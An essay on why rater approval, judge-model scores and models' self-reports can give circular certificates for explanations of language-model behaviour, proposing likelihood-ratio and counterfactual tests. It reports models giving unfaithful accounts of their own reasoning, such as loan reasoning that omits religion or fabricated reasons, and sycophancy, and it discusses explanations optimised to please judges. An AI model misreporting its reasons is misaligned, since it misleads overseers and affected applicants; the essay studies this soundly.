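# Circularity in Certifying Explanations of Model Behaviour by Rater Judgement or Self-Report

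## What it takes to certify an explanation of a model's behaviour

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do by training on a very large body of writing. Organisations use or are trying out such models for fact-checking, clinical decision support and screening job applicants. Anyone who has to rely on the output or answer for it will eventually want to know why the model produced it.

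An explanation of a model's behaviour states what caused that behaviour, or what an internal part of the model does. Certifying an explanation means offering evidence, called a certificate, that it is correct. The certificate can be a rating, a score, an experiment or a self-report (a model's own statement about why it behaved as it did, or about its states and tendencies). Every certificate presupposes a criterion, which is the standard for judging an explanation correct.

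Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to certify because developers write only the training process, not the model's rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points this out, and adds that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms the model learns. A bank that rejects an applicant using its own scoring formula can find the reason in the formula. If it uses a language model instead, it has only the model's computations to examine, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts these in the billions for every word the model writes.

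### What an explanation can be about

Many explanations concern a single answer, such as why a model rejected a particular application. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual term for these, local explanations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most to the answer; free-text explanations, which give a reason in ordinary sentences; and chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to make models better at arithmetic and other tasks with several steps. Readers can also inspect it as an account of how the model reached its answer, though that account may or may not be accurate.

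An explanation can also describe a general tendency, for instance that a model approves formally worded loan applications more often than casual ones. This is a claim about many inputs, so one well-explained rejection does little to support it. *Position* (2026), a paper on models' descriptions of themselves, makes a related distinction between explanations of which difference between two nearly identical inputs changed the behaviour and explanations of what a whole set of cases has in common.

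Other explanations describe an internal part of the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that someone has described in words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) obtains features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the activations as a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. One of these features responds to phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its description mentions directional movement, often a return or a reversal.

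A description of this kind covers when the feature is active, but not what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found another feature that causes the model to produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description of the input predicts when the feature is active. A certificate therefore has to specify whether it supports a claim about when a feature is active or about what it does. For example, good evidence that a feature responds to mentions of income would not show whether the feature influences a loan decision.

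### Why the true cause is usually unknown

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They found several computations running in parallel. One path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Almost any reader would accept this explanation, but it describes a different procedure from the one the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

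Such a comparison is rarely available. Anthropic reports that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. It also reports that a person needs a few hours to interpret the result for a prompt of tens of words. For most behaviours, nobody has done this work.

Testing an explanation of a model differs from testing the model because there is no answer key. A tester can compare a fracture detector's outputs with patients' actual fractures, but has no list of the detector's actual reasons against which to check an explanation. The online textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data can supply something resembling it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which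 presents a tool that turns activations into readable text, acknowledges that nobody can directly check such a text for accuracy because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Researchers can know the right explanation in advance if they build a small network by hand or plant a cause in a model during training, but that knowledge covers only the case they built.

How a reasonable decision-maker would have proceeded is a poor guide to how a model did, but people tend to fall back on their sense of it when there is no answer key. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants by texture more than by shape, or fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also describe a small network, similar to a language model, that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a technique for splitting a signal into waves. Researchers understood that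 last strategy only in retrospect, and few people would have picked it beforehand from a list of candidate explanations.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its readers, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg credited earlier authors for both terms, but they insisted that researchers say which of the two they are measuring, and showed how often the field had conflated them.

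An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose that developers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations written by people. Its output will read like a good human explanation because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties the text to the model's actual process. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has been given a false reason that is easy to believe. They think this may be the worst case.

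They concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, since a rater (a person who judges an explanation) who has watched the model's decisions change under controlled changes to the input knows something about what causes those decisions without understanding the whole model. But the argument holds for the usual rating task, in which the rater reads only an input, an output and an explanation and reports whether the explanation makes sense.

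Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation by its usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

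Both properties come in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs. In practice, a certifier could find evidence that an explanation is "correct for applications of this type, in most cases", but almost never that it is correct without qualification.

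*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to texts generated from activations. A text that describes the model as deciding to soften bad news is highly plausible but could be unfaithful. A text could also correspond closely to the activation but be in a private code that no person can read. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but only questionably faithful, and cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

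A definition of faithfulness still has to be turned into a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the 2020 framework leaves the operational details open, and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Many other measures exist, but they do not agree well. When Sun trained models to score higher on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, their scores on other measures did not consistently rise. Sun argues that, without an observable ground truth, it remains unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness, mere consistency among a model's outputs, or something narrower still.

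### Where judgement enters

Certifying an explanation involves judgement in writing the explanation, scoring it, and checking that the scoring can be trusted. A person or a model may do each of these.

An explanation depends on which examples its writer sees. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 short passages in which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. Passages with the strongest activity led to concise descriptions that missed the weaker cases, while passages from the whole range sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be informative. Sharkey and colleagues report a study in which human annotators likewise found very different meanings for the same direction in a model's activations, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

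The simplest way to score an explanation is to ask a rater, or a judge model (a language model in the rater's place), whether it seems right. Other procedures use measurements. In an early large case, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons, or single computing units, of the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted from each explanation how active the neuron would be on given texts, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the recorded activity. A bad explanation can fail this test even if it reads well, and most explanations did score poorly. Even a high score certifies only a limited claim, because OpenAI notes that the explanations describe a correlation between text and activity and leave out the mechanism behind the activity and its effects on the output.

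Researchers then need a reason to trust the scorer, and many check it against human judgement. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the OpenAI team checked that people preferred the explanations with high scores, partly to rule out explanations that predicted activity in ways no reader could follow. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings of 81 feature descriptions across 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a description that fits the active words. Their best automatic score, which tests whether a model can use the description to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Two scores that take less computation had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.32. In *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of how models distribute text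 among specialised sub-networks, two people and a judge model labelled the same examples independently. The judge model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other, and the study treats it as a reliable proxy for human judgements of interpretability.

The value of such agreement depends on whether people can settle the question by reading. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to decide whether written reasoning cites a given factor, such as the applicant's religion, as a ground for the decision. Two people labelled 100 samples, and the judge model matched their consensus in 84% of cases. That is a sensible check, because a careful reader can see what the reasoning cites. But a reader can't see from the reasoning whether religion influenced the decision. To answer that question, Arcuschin and colleagues changed the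 applications and counted the resulting decisions, rather than asking readers. If they had checked a judge model's judgements about causes against raters' judgements, even a perfect match would have shown only that the model and the raters agreed.

### One model, two explanations

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications, and an auditor has to certify an explanation of the rejections. According to explanation A, the model rejects applicants because their income is low. According to explanation B, it rejects them because of their postcode. Raters who read the applications alongside both explanations prefer A. When asked, the model also gives low income as its reason. The auditor then runs the same applications through the model twice more, first changing only the stated income and then changing only the postcode.

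| | Explanation A: low income | Explanation B: postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | preferred | not preferred |
| Model's self-report | given as the reason | not given |
| Decisions that change after the edit | 2% | 40% |

Explanation A is more plausible than B, because a lender ought to look at income and a bank would expect a loan officer to write something close to A. The edits are a counterfactual test, which changes the input or the model's internals and measures whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The results strongly favour B and are strong evidence against A as a general account of the rejections, but they do not fully establish B. They depend on how far the auditor raised or lowered the incomes, and the postcode may matter only in combination with other details. The 2% figure also leaves open that a few applicants may have been rejected because of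 their income.

Real models show milder versions of the same pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in one attribute. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding one sentence about religious affiliation reversed some decisions, and the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The written reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, the reasoning treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected application and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one. Across the loan task, the effects that the models mostly left unmentioned ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These are net differences in approval rates, so they are not directly comparable with the invented 40%, which counts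 every decision that changed in either direction.

A reader who saw only one application from such a pair would have found a respectable financial argument and no reason to doubt it. The raters in the invented bank are in the same position. Their agreement with the model may not be independent evidence, because the model learned from human writing what a good reason for refusing a loan sounds like, and the raters may be applying the same idea. Trusting the raters because the model agrees with them, and the model because the raters find it convincing, comes close to epistemic circularity, which means defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. What would make a rater's approval, or the model's word, evidence for explanation A?

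## How to tell whether a certificate is circular

A rater's approval or a model's self-report supports an explanation only if raters or models tend to be right about why models behave as they do. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how to establish that a source of information is reliable, and whether the source itself can help. They have mostly had people's own senses and reasoning in mind.

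### Asking a man whether he is honest

In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected to a circular argument by René Descartes. Descartes had worried that a malignant being might have given him deceptive senses, memory and reason, and he tried to remove the worry by proving that there is a God who does not deceive. Reid replied that deceptive faculties could have misled Descartes in that very proof. In the modernised wording of Early Modern Texts, he wrote that using reasoning to prove that reason is not deceptive is as absurd as trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the man would say yes whether he was honest or not. Reid still thought that people have to accept the reliability of their reason as a first principle, without proof.

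Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave epistemic circularity its modern name and distinguished it from the simpler fault of logical circularity. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "p, therefore p". An argument is epistemically circular if its conclusion is not among the premises, but anyone defending the premises would end up relying on it.

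Alston's example is sense perception. Someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. Alston looks too, and finds that the belief is true. Suppose he does this for a large sample of such beliefs and 97% are true. He can then argue from this track record that perception is reliable. He doesn't use the reliability of perception as a premise, but he learned every premise by looking. Asking a second person or taking a photograph would not help, because someone still has to hear the answer or see the picture. Pointing out that perception leads to successful predictions would not help either, because people use their senses to check predictions.

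Jonathan Vogel described a more everyday case in 2000. Roxanne's car has a petrol gauge that works well, but she has never checked it and has no other information about the tank. One day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

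The inference would be very strong if Roxanne were entitled to its premises. Barnett, in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), considers a gauge that picks one of five readings at random, which would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million times. But Roxanne never compared the gauge with the tank. She compared each reading with a belief she had taken from that same reading, so the two were bound to match.

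Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, defines an epistemically circular argument as one that concludes that a source is reliable, using premises that come from that source and that nobody has checked in any other way. If Roxanne had checked her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank each day, or had noticed that the needle fell as she drove and rose when she filled up, she would have had an ordinary, non-circular track record for the gauge.

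### Justifying a belief and convincing a doubter

Alston did not think epistemic circularity makes an argument worthless. On many theories of knowledge, a person has good reason to believe what she sees as long as the belief comes from her senses in the normal way and nothing counts against it. She does not first have to show that her senses are reliable. If these theories are right, she has good reason to accept each premise of the track-record argument, and the argument can give her good reason to accept its conclusion. Some people would still want her to justify the reliability of her senses first. Alston replied that this justification would need its own justification, and so on without end. Since the demand has to stop somewhere, he saw no reason to make it in the first place.

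But he accepted that the argument cannot convince someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will doubt the premises too. In a later book he objected more harshly that crystal-ball gazers can equally claim that if their method is reliable, its record will show it, so the argument offers "a stone instead of bread" to people who want to know which methods to trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles the two positions by distinguishing showing something in the epistemic sense, which takes a good argument from justified premises, from showing it in the dialectical sense, which takes an argument that the audience can accept.

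A certificate has to settle doubt about an explanation, because that doubt is why an auditor or a regulator asks for one. A circular certificate can't do this, even if Alston is right about what a person may believe, because its argument works only for people who already trust the raters or the model.

Roxanne's argument has a problem even though nobody in her story doubts the gauge. She doesn't know whether it works, and most philosophers think that reading it for ten days should not change that. In 2002 Stewart Cohen formulated a principle that would explain why: a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. Under this principle, Roxanne never learns from the gauge how full the tank is, so her argument has no premises to start from.

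As *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* points out, anyone who accepts Cohen's principle faces a version of the problem of the criterion, which the sceptics of ancient Greece raised. To know that a belief from some source is true, a person must first know that the source is reliable. But to know that the source is reliable, she must first know that some of the beliefs it produces are true. Neither can come first, and checking the source against another source only moves the problem, since that source needs a check as well. If both requirements hold, nobody knows anything.

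Many philosophers, including Alston, therefore reject Cohen's principle, according to *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*. They then have to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. Others keep a version of the principle but hold, like Crispin Wright, that people may assume without evidence that their senses are reliable. Critics reply that this shows at most that trusting the senses is practical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution is completely satisfactory. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) re-examines whether a way of forming beliefs can certify its own legitimacy.

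Certifiers can leave this dispute open, because it concerns what Alston calls basic sources. A source is basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. Perception and memory may well be basic, but a petrol gauge is not, and neither is a rater's opinion of an explanation or a model's account of its own reasons. The auditor in the loan example could edit the applications and count the decisions that changed. That check depends on eyesight and arithmetic, but nobody who questions the explanation is questioning those. For practical purposes, a check is independent of a source if a fault in the source would not produce a matching fault in the check. A dipstick is independent of the petrol gauge because a stuck needle does not affect it.

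### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains what is wrong with bootstrapping without first settling what knowledge is. Roxanne can predict before she starts that she will find a match every day. She will end up believing that the gauge is reliable whether or not it is, because nothing in her procedure could reveal a fault. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and argues that no correct theory of justification can allow one, so an inquiry cannot support a claim that it could not have counted against.

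He illustrates the point with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests. If the rumour is true the jester must tell true stories, and if it is false he must invent convincing ones, on pain of death. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard a similar performance either way.

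Some philosophers have built this idea into a condition on knowledge called sensitivity: a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Beliefs based on bootstrapping seem to fail this condition. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman argued that if vision were randomly unreliable, people would see a mass of contradictory things and would notice. A source's own output can therefore expose random error but not systematic error. Likewise, close agreement among a panel of raters is good evidence that they are not guessing, but they would agree just as closely if they all made the same mistake.

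Sensitivity is also too strict as a general rule, since some ordinary knowledge from past experience fails it. A graded version is more useful to a certifier, who usually needs only that a false explanation be much less likely to be approved than a true one.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The graded version compares two probabilities:

P(approval | true) / P(approval | false)

The numerator of the ratio is the probability that the source approves an explanation if it is true, and the denominator is the probability that the source approves it if it is false. "Approval" can be a rater's yes, a score above some threshold, or a model's statement that the explanation gives its reason. "True" means correct by a criterion that does not depend on the source. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the approval provides no evidence. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the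 approval supports the explanation.

The probability that an explanation is true after approval also depends on its probability before approval, called the prior. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidate explanations are true, so the prior is 0.30, and that two judges look at all 1,000.

| | Lenient judge | Discriminating judge |
|---|---|---|
| P(approval given true) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| P(approval given false) | 0.85 | 0.10 |
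| True explanations approved | 270 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| False explanations approved | 595 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 8 |
| Probability that an approved explanation is true | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The lenient judge approves 865 explanations, of which 270 (31%) are true, so its approval raises the probability that an explanation is true by only one percentage point. The discriminating judge approves 310, of which 240 (77%) are true. If a report gave only the share of true explanations that each judge approves, the lenient judge would look better, because it approves 90% of them.

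Even a ratio of 8 can leave an explanation more likely false than true. If only 5% of the candidates are true, the discriminating judge's approval raises the probability that an explanation is true to about 30%. The prior can easily be this low when the candidates come from a long list of guesses, so a certificate should include the prior, or at least the source of the candidates.

### Why approvals alone do not reveal the two rates

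Nobody can read the two rates off a judge's approvals. The share of explanations that a judge approves depends on three unknown numbers:

approval rate = (share true × P(approval | true)) + (share false × P(approval | false))

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this relation for judge models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. For the lenient judge above, it gives an approval rate of 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.85, or 86.5%. An excellent judge that approves 95% of true explanations and 10% of false ones has the same approval rate if 90% of the explanations it sees are true (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10). An approved explanation has a 31% chance of being true in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. Collecting more approvals would give a more precise estimate of the approval rate but would not show which case is the real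 one.

Separating them requires labelled cases, which are explanations already known to be true or false by some other means. The share of true cases that the judge approves estimates the ratio's numerator, and the share of false cases approved estimates its denominator. People who validate a judge tend to collect good examples and can easily forget false cases, which leaves the denominator a guess.

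Once both rates are known, a long-established correction estimates the share of explanations that are true. It subtracts the false-approval rate from the overall approval rate and divides the result by the difference between the two rates. For the lenient judge this is (0.865 − 0.85) / (0.90 − 0.85), which gives the correct share, 0.30. But if the measured approval rate had been two points higher, at 0.885, the formula would have given 0.70. The same error with the discriminating judge would have moved the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.33. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable with weak judges, and recommends that evaluators report both rates, the number of labelled cases and a confidence interval. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and about 200 labelled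 cases are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

Treating people's labels as the truth is reasonable when the question is whether 4 + 7 = 11, but a rater's label on an explanation of a model's behaviour usually records only another person's approval, not whether the explanation is correct.

### Four circles

Certificates for explanations can become circular in at least four ways, each of which a certifier can look for with one question.

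| Circle | Question to ask | Answer that reveals the circle |
|---|---|---|
| The judgements define the criterion | Could every rater approve the explanation and it still be wrong? | No |
| The source vouches for itself | Would an unreliable source have given the same assurance? | Yes |
| The source and its validator share errors | When the source is wrong, does the validator tend to agree with it? | Yes |
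| The explanation was optimised to please the judge | Did this judge's approval, or a prediction of it, help to shape or select the explanation? | Yes |

**The judgements define the criterion.** Suppose a developer counts an explanation as correct if most raters approve it, and then reports that the raters are highly accurate. By this definition, the raters as a group approve every correct explanation and no incorrect one, so the likelihood ratio is infinite for any group of raters, however little they know about the model. The circle is harder to spot when a judge model stands between the explanation and the raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which judge models wrote out reasons for their scores. Several found that this brought the scores closer to human judgements. Some also examined whether the reasons were coherent or stable, but none tested whether they were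 faithful.

**The source vouches for itself.** Reid's example is a man who says that he is honest. Barnett gives a version in which the effect can be calculated. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. Knights and knaves would always say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. If Raymond initially thought the three equally likely, he should raise the probability that the stranger is a knight from 0.33 to 0.40, and do the same for a knave. The answer makes it less likely that the stranger is a fool, but doesn't help Raymond tell whether he is a knight or a knave. Asking a model whether its explanation was accurate has the same weakness, because a model that gives inaccurate explanations may well say that they are accurate.

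Barnett argues that it is a mistake to trust a questionable source on any subject, including itself, more than the evidence of its reliability warrants. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing at yes-or-no questions, its answer normally deserves 75% confidence (half of 100% plus half of 50%). Hearing a hundred more answers does not raise this figure unless someone checks some of them. On this view a self-report can be evidence, but judging how much weight it deserves requires independent evidence of the source's reliability.

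*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example of an outside check. The researchers inserted reasoning into a model's chain of thought that led it to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. A judge model that could see the inserted reasoning classified each reply as disclosing the reasoning's influence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. Because the researchers had supplied the reasoning, they did not have to rely on the model's account of what had influenced it.

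**The source and its validator share errors.** A second opinion adds little if it comes from someone who makes the same mistakes. Suppose two discriminating judges from the table approve the same explanation. If their errors are unrelated, their joint approval has a likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 = 64 and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.96. If the second judge always repeats the first judge's verdict, the ratio stays at 8 and the probability at 0.77, even though the certificate would look the same.

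*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes the risk of circularity when judge models share biases, training data or design with the system they evaluate. Their scores don't separate whether a text answers the reader's need from whether it "sounds like what an LLM would write". Adding people does not automatically help, because if a model proposes each label and a person only reviews it, the model's errors can end up in the labels, and a judge model calibrated on those labels will inherit them.

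*The Granularity Gap* (2026) is a more careful example. It measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in Google's Gemini models, and uses a Gemini model as the judge. To reduce the circularity, the researchers also ran a judge from another family, DeepSeek V3, and asked people to rate 73 responses, chosen mainly because the Gemini judge's votes on them had varied. They rightly treat the human ratings as a consistency check and not as independent ground truth. A judge from another company can catch errors peculiar to Gemini, but it may miss errors that both models learned from similar text.

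*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes much further and argues that using a language model to judge a language model's output is circular by construction. On this view, both models produce the same kind of judgement, so neither a better model nor better calibration can help. That conclusion is too strong. However similar the two models are, the judge's approval is evidence if it approves 80% of true explanations and 10% of false ones, as labelled by experiments that relied on neither model's opinion. Roxanne's gauge would likewise become informative once she had checked it with a dipstick. The argument holds for calibration that only compares one model's judgements with another's, since that provides no independently labelled cases.

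**The explanation was optimised to win the judge's approval.** In this case, a judge that passed every earlier test can stop being informative. Suppose a developer has a program write 20 versions of an explanation and submits whichever one the discriminating judge approves. If the underlying explanation is false, each version has a 10% chance of approval, so the chance that at least one is approved is 88%, assuming independence. If the explanation is true, at least one is almost certain to be approved. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 1.14, and approval raises the probability that the explanation is true from 0.30 to only 0.33. Real versions of one explanation resemble each other, so the drop would usually be smaller, but training a model on a judge's approvals can involve far more than 20 attempts.

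The king in Titelbaum's story made this mistake when he ordered convincing tales and then checked whether they were convincing. An optimised explanation can still be true, as the jester's stories were, but rates measured on ordinary explanations no longer apply to it. A certifier therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tried and whether approval was used in training, and has to measure the two rates again on explanations produced in the same way.

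### When there is no circle

Some certificates claim only that readers find an explanation clear or useful. The readers' judgement is then the proper criterion, and asking them is the most direct test. Because the claim is about the raters' opinion, it is not a problem that they could not all be wrong.

In such cases, judge models can fail by disagreeing with the readers. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had 12 people and a set of judge models rate 24 explanations of software failures. The judge models passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while the people passed 58%. If brevity means being short enough for human readers, the judge models were too lenient. The people were never unanimous about brevity, so a certificate of this kind should state what share of readers were satisfied and describe the readers.

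The same study found that judge models agreed well with people on whether an explanation identified the cause of a failure. That agreement doesn't settle whether the explanation is correct, but a programmer can test it by changing the suspected line of code and seeing whether the failure disappears. Similarly, readers can report that an explanation felt useful, but to certify that it helped them make better decisions, someone has to compare their decisions with and without it.

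## Using human raters and expert explanations as the standard

A claim about what caused an answer is also a claim about what the model would have done without that cause. Explanation A in the loan example implies that the model would have approved many of the rejected applicants if they had stated higher incomes. Raters who only read the applications have no evidence about that. Researchers still often use people as the standard, either by asking raters to score explanations or by comparing new explanations with expert-written ones.

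### What a rater would need to see

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists four conditions that a model's written reasoning must meet to be a faithful explanation of its answer. Each condition requires different evidence.

| Condition | Evidence needed | Can a reader find it in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance: the steps affect the answer | The model's answers when someone removes or changes a step | No |
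| Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the reasoning | The model's answers without the reasoning | No |
| Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause | Tests of causes that the reasoning leaves out, such as the postcode | Only if there is an obvious gap |
| Soundness: the reasoning holds together in terms that people can follow | The reasoning itself | Mostly |

Most raters see only the text, and the text is a weak guide to which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two steps in a model's solution to a geometry problem, both of which suggest there may be an error. They restarted the model many times from before and after each step. The first step made no difference to how often the model reached its final answer, while the second raised that rate from about 52% to about 94%.

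### Asking readers which step mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can find such causes by reading. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school maths problems and wrote out their reasoning, which the researchers split into sentences, or steps. To find what influenced a step, they deleted one earlier step at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the step again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new step clearly differed in meaning from the original, the deleted step had influenced it. A judge model compared the meanings, and the researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 200 that they checked by hand.

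Each test question showed a problem, the model's reasoning up to a "target" step, and four highlighted earlier steps. Deleting exactly one of the four would change the target step, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model would write instead. All 80 participants had a university degree and spoke English as their first language. They answered the same 50 questions, averaged 52 seconds on each, and could earn a bonus for a high score.

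One problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target step says that each sprint is 60 metres. It depends on the earlier step "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model starts to plan what to find first. A reader might well pick the earlier step that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting that step makes no difference, presumably because the problem itself still gives the distance.

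| Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average participant | 29% |
| Best participant | 48% |
| Questions about Qwen-3's reasoning | 21% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 38% |
| Most popular answer, where at least half the participants agreed | 40% |

A scientific background, a higher degree or more time on a question made no significant difference. Participants picked the influential step 29% of the time and each of the other three about 24% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. One participant's choice therefore raises the probability that the chosen step is the influential one from 25% to 29%.

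Agreement among participants improved accuracy a little. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, far more than chance would produce. These shared answers were right on 10 of the 25 questions, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Random guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time. Accuracy fell as Levy and colleagues required more participants to agree.

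The test defines influence narrowly. A step counts as influential if deleting it changes what the model writes next, whether or not the final answer changes, and both models solved every problem. A step also counts as having no influence if the same information appears elsewhere. In a problem about sheep, participants most often chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The reasoning repeats this fact just before the target step, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. Participants who chose it may have been right about what information the model used. The 29% is therefore not a general accuracy rate for raters, but anyone who relies on readers to identify which steps mattered now needs evidence that readers can do it.

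### Labelling faithfulness by reading

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used readers' judgements as the standard for scoring other methods. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each one faithful or unfaithful to the model's internal reasoning.

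The annotators were instructed to read the question, the chain of thought and the final answer. They did not see the model's activations or what the model did when a step or a detail of the question changed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, and say that the labels rest on "observable signals". The most common signals were skipping a necessary step (24%) and arguing at length for the chosen answer while neglecting the alternatives (20%). Another was reversing a conclusion without saying why.

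The label "unfaithful" has some basis when a chain of thought skips a necessary step and still arrives at the right answer, because something outside the text probably helped to produce that answer. "Faithful" means only that two careful readers found no such sign. In the loan example, they would probably label a coherent argument from low income "faithful", even though changing the postcode altered far more decisions.

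Even the label "unfaithful" can depend on the reader. One chain of thought traces "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it did not originally stand for a phrase. The annotators marked it unfaithful, judging that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but another reader could find the steps consistent.

The labels also vary with whether the model's answer was right. According to the study's counts, the annotators labelled 52% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, against 23% of those with right answers. We cannot tell from the labels whether models are actually less faithful when they are wrong or readers look harder for faults in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

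Shen and colleagues then scored eleven detection methods against the labels. Judge models, which read the same text with nearly the same definitions as the annotators, generally did best. Methods that changed the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed generally did worse. The researchers reasonably point out that changing an unimportant step reveals little. But because the annotators labelled the chains by reading them, a method that correctly flagged an unfaithful chain with no visible flaws would be marked wrong. The researchers leave open whether their signals match the model's actual decision process, and plan to investigate this with tools that examine the model's internals.

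### Why agreement is not accuracy

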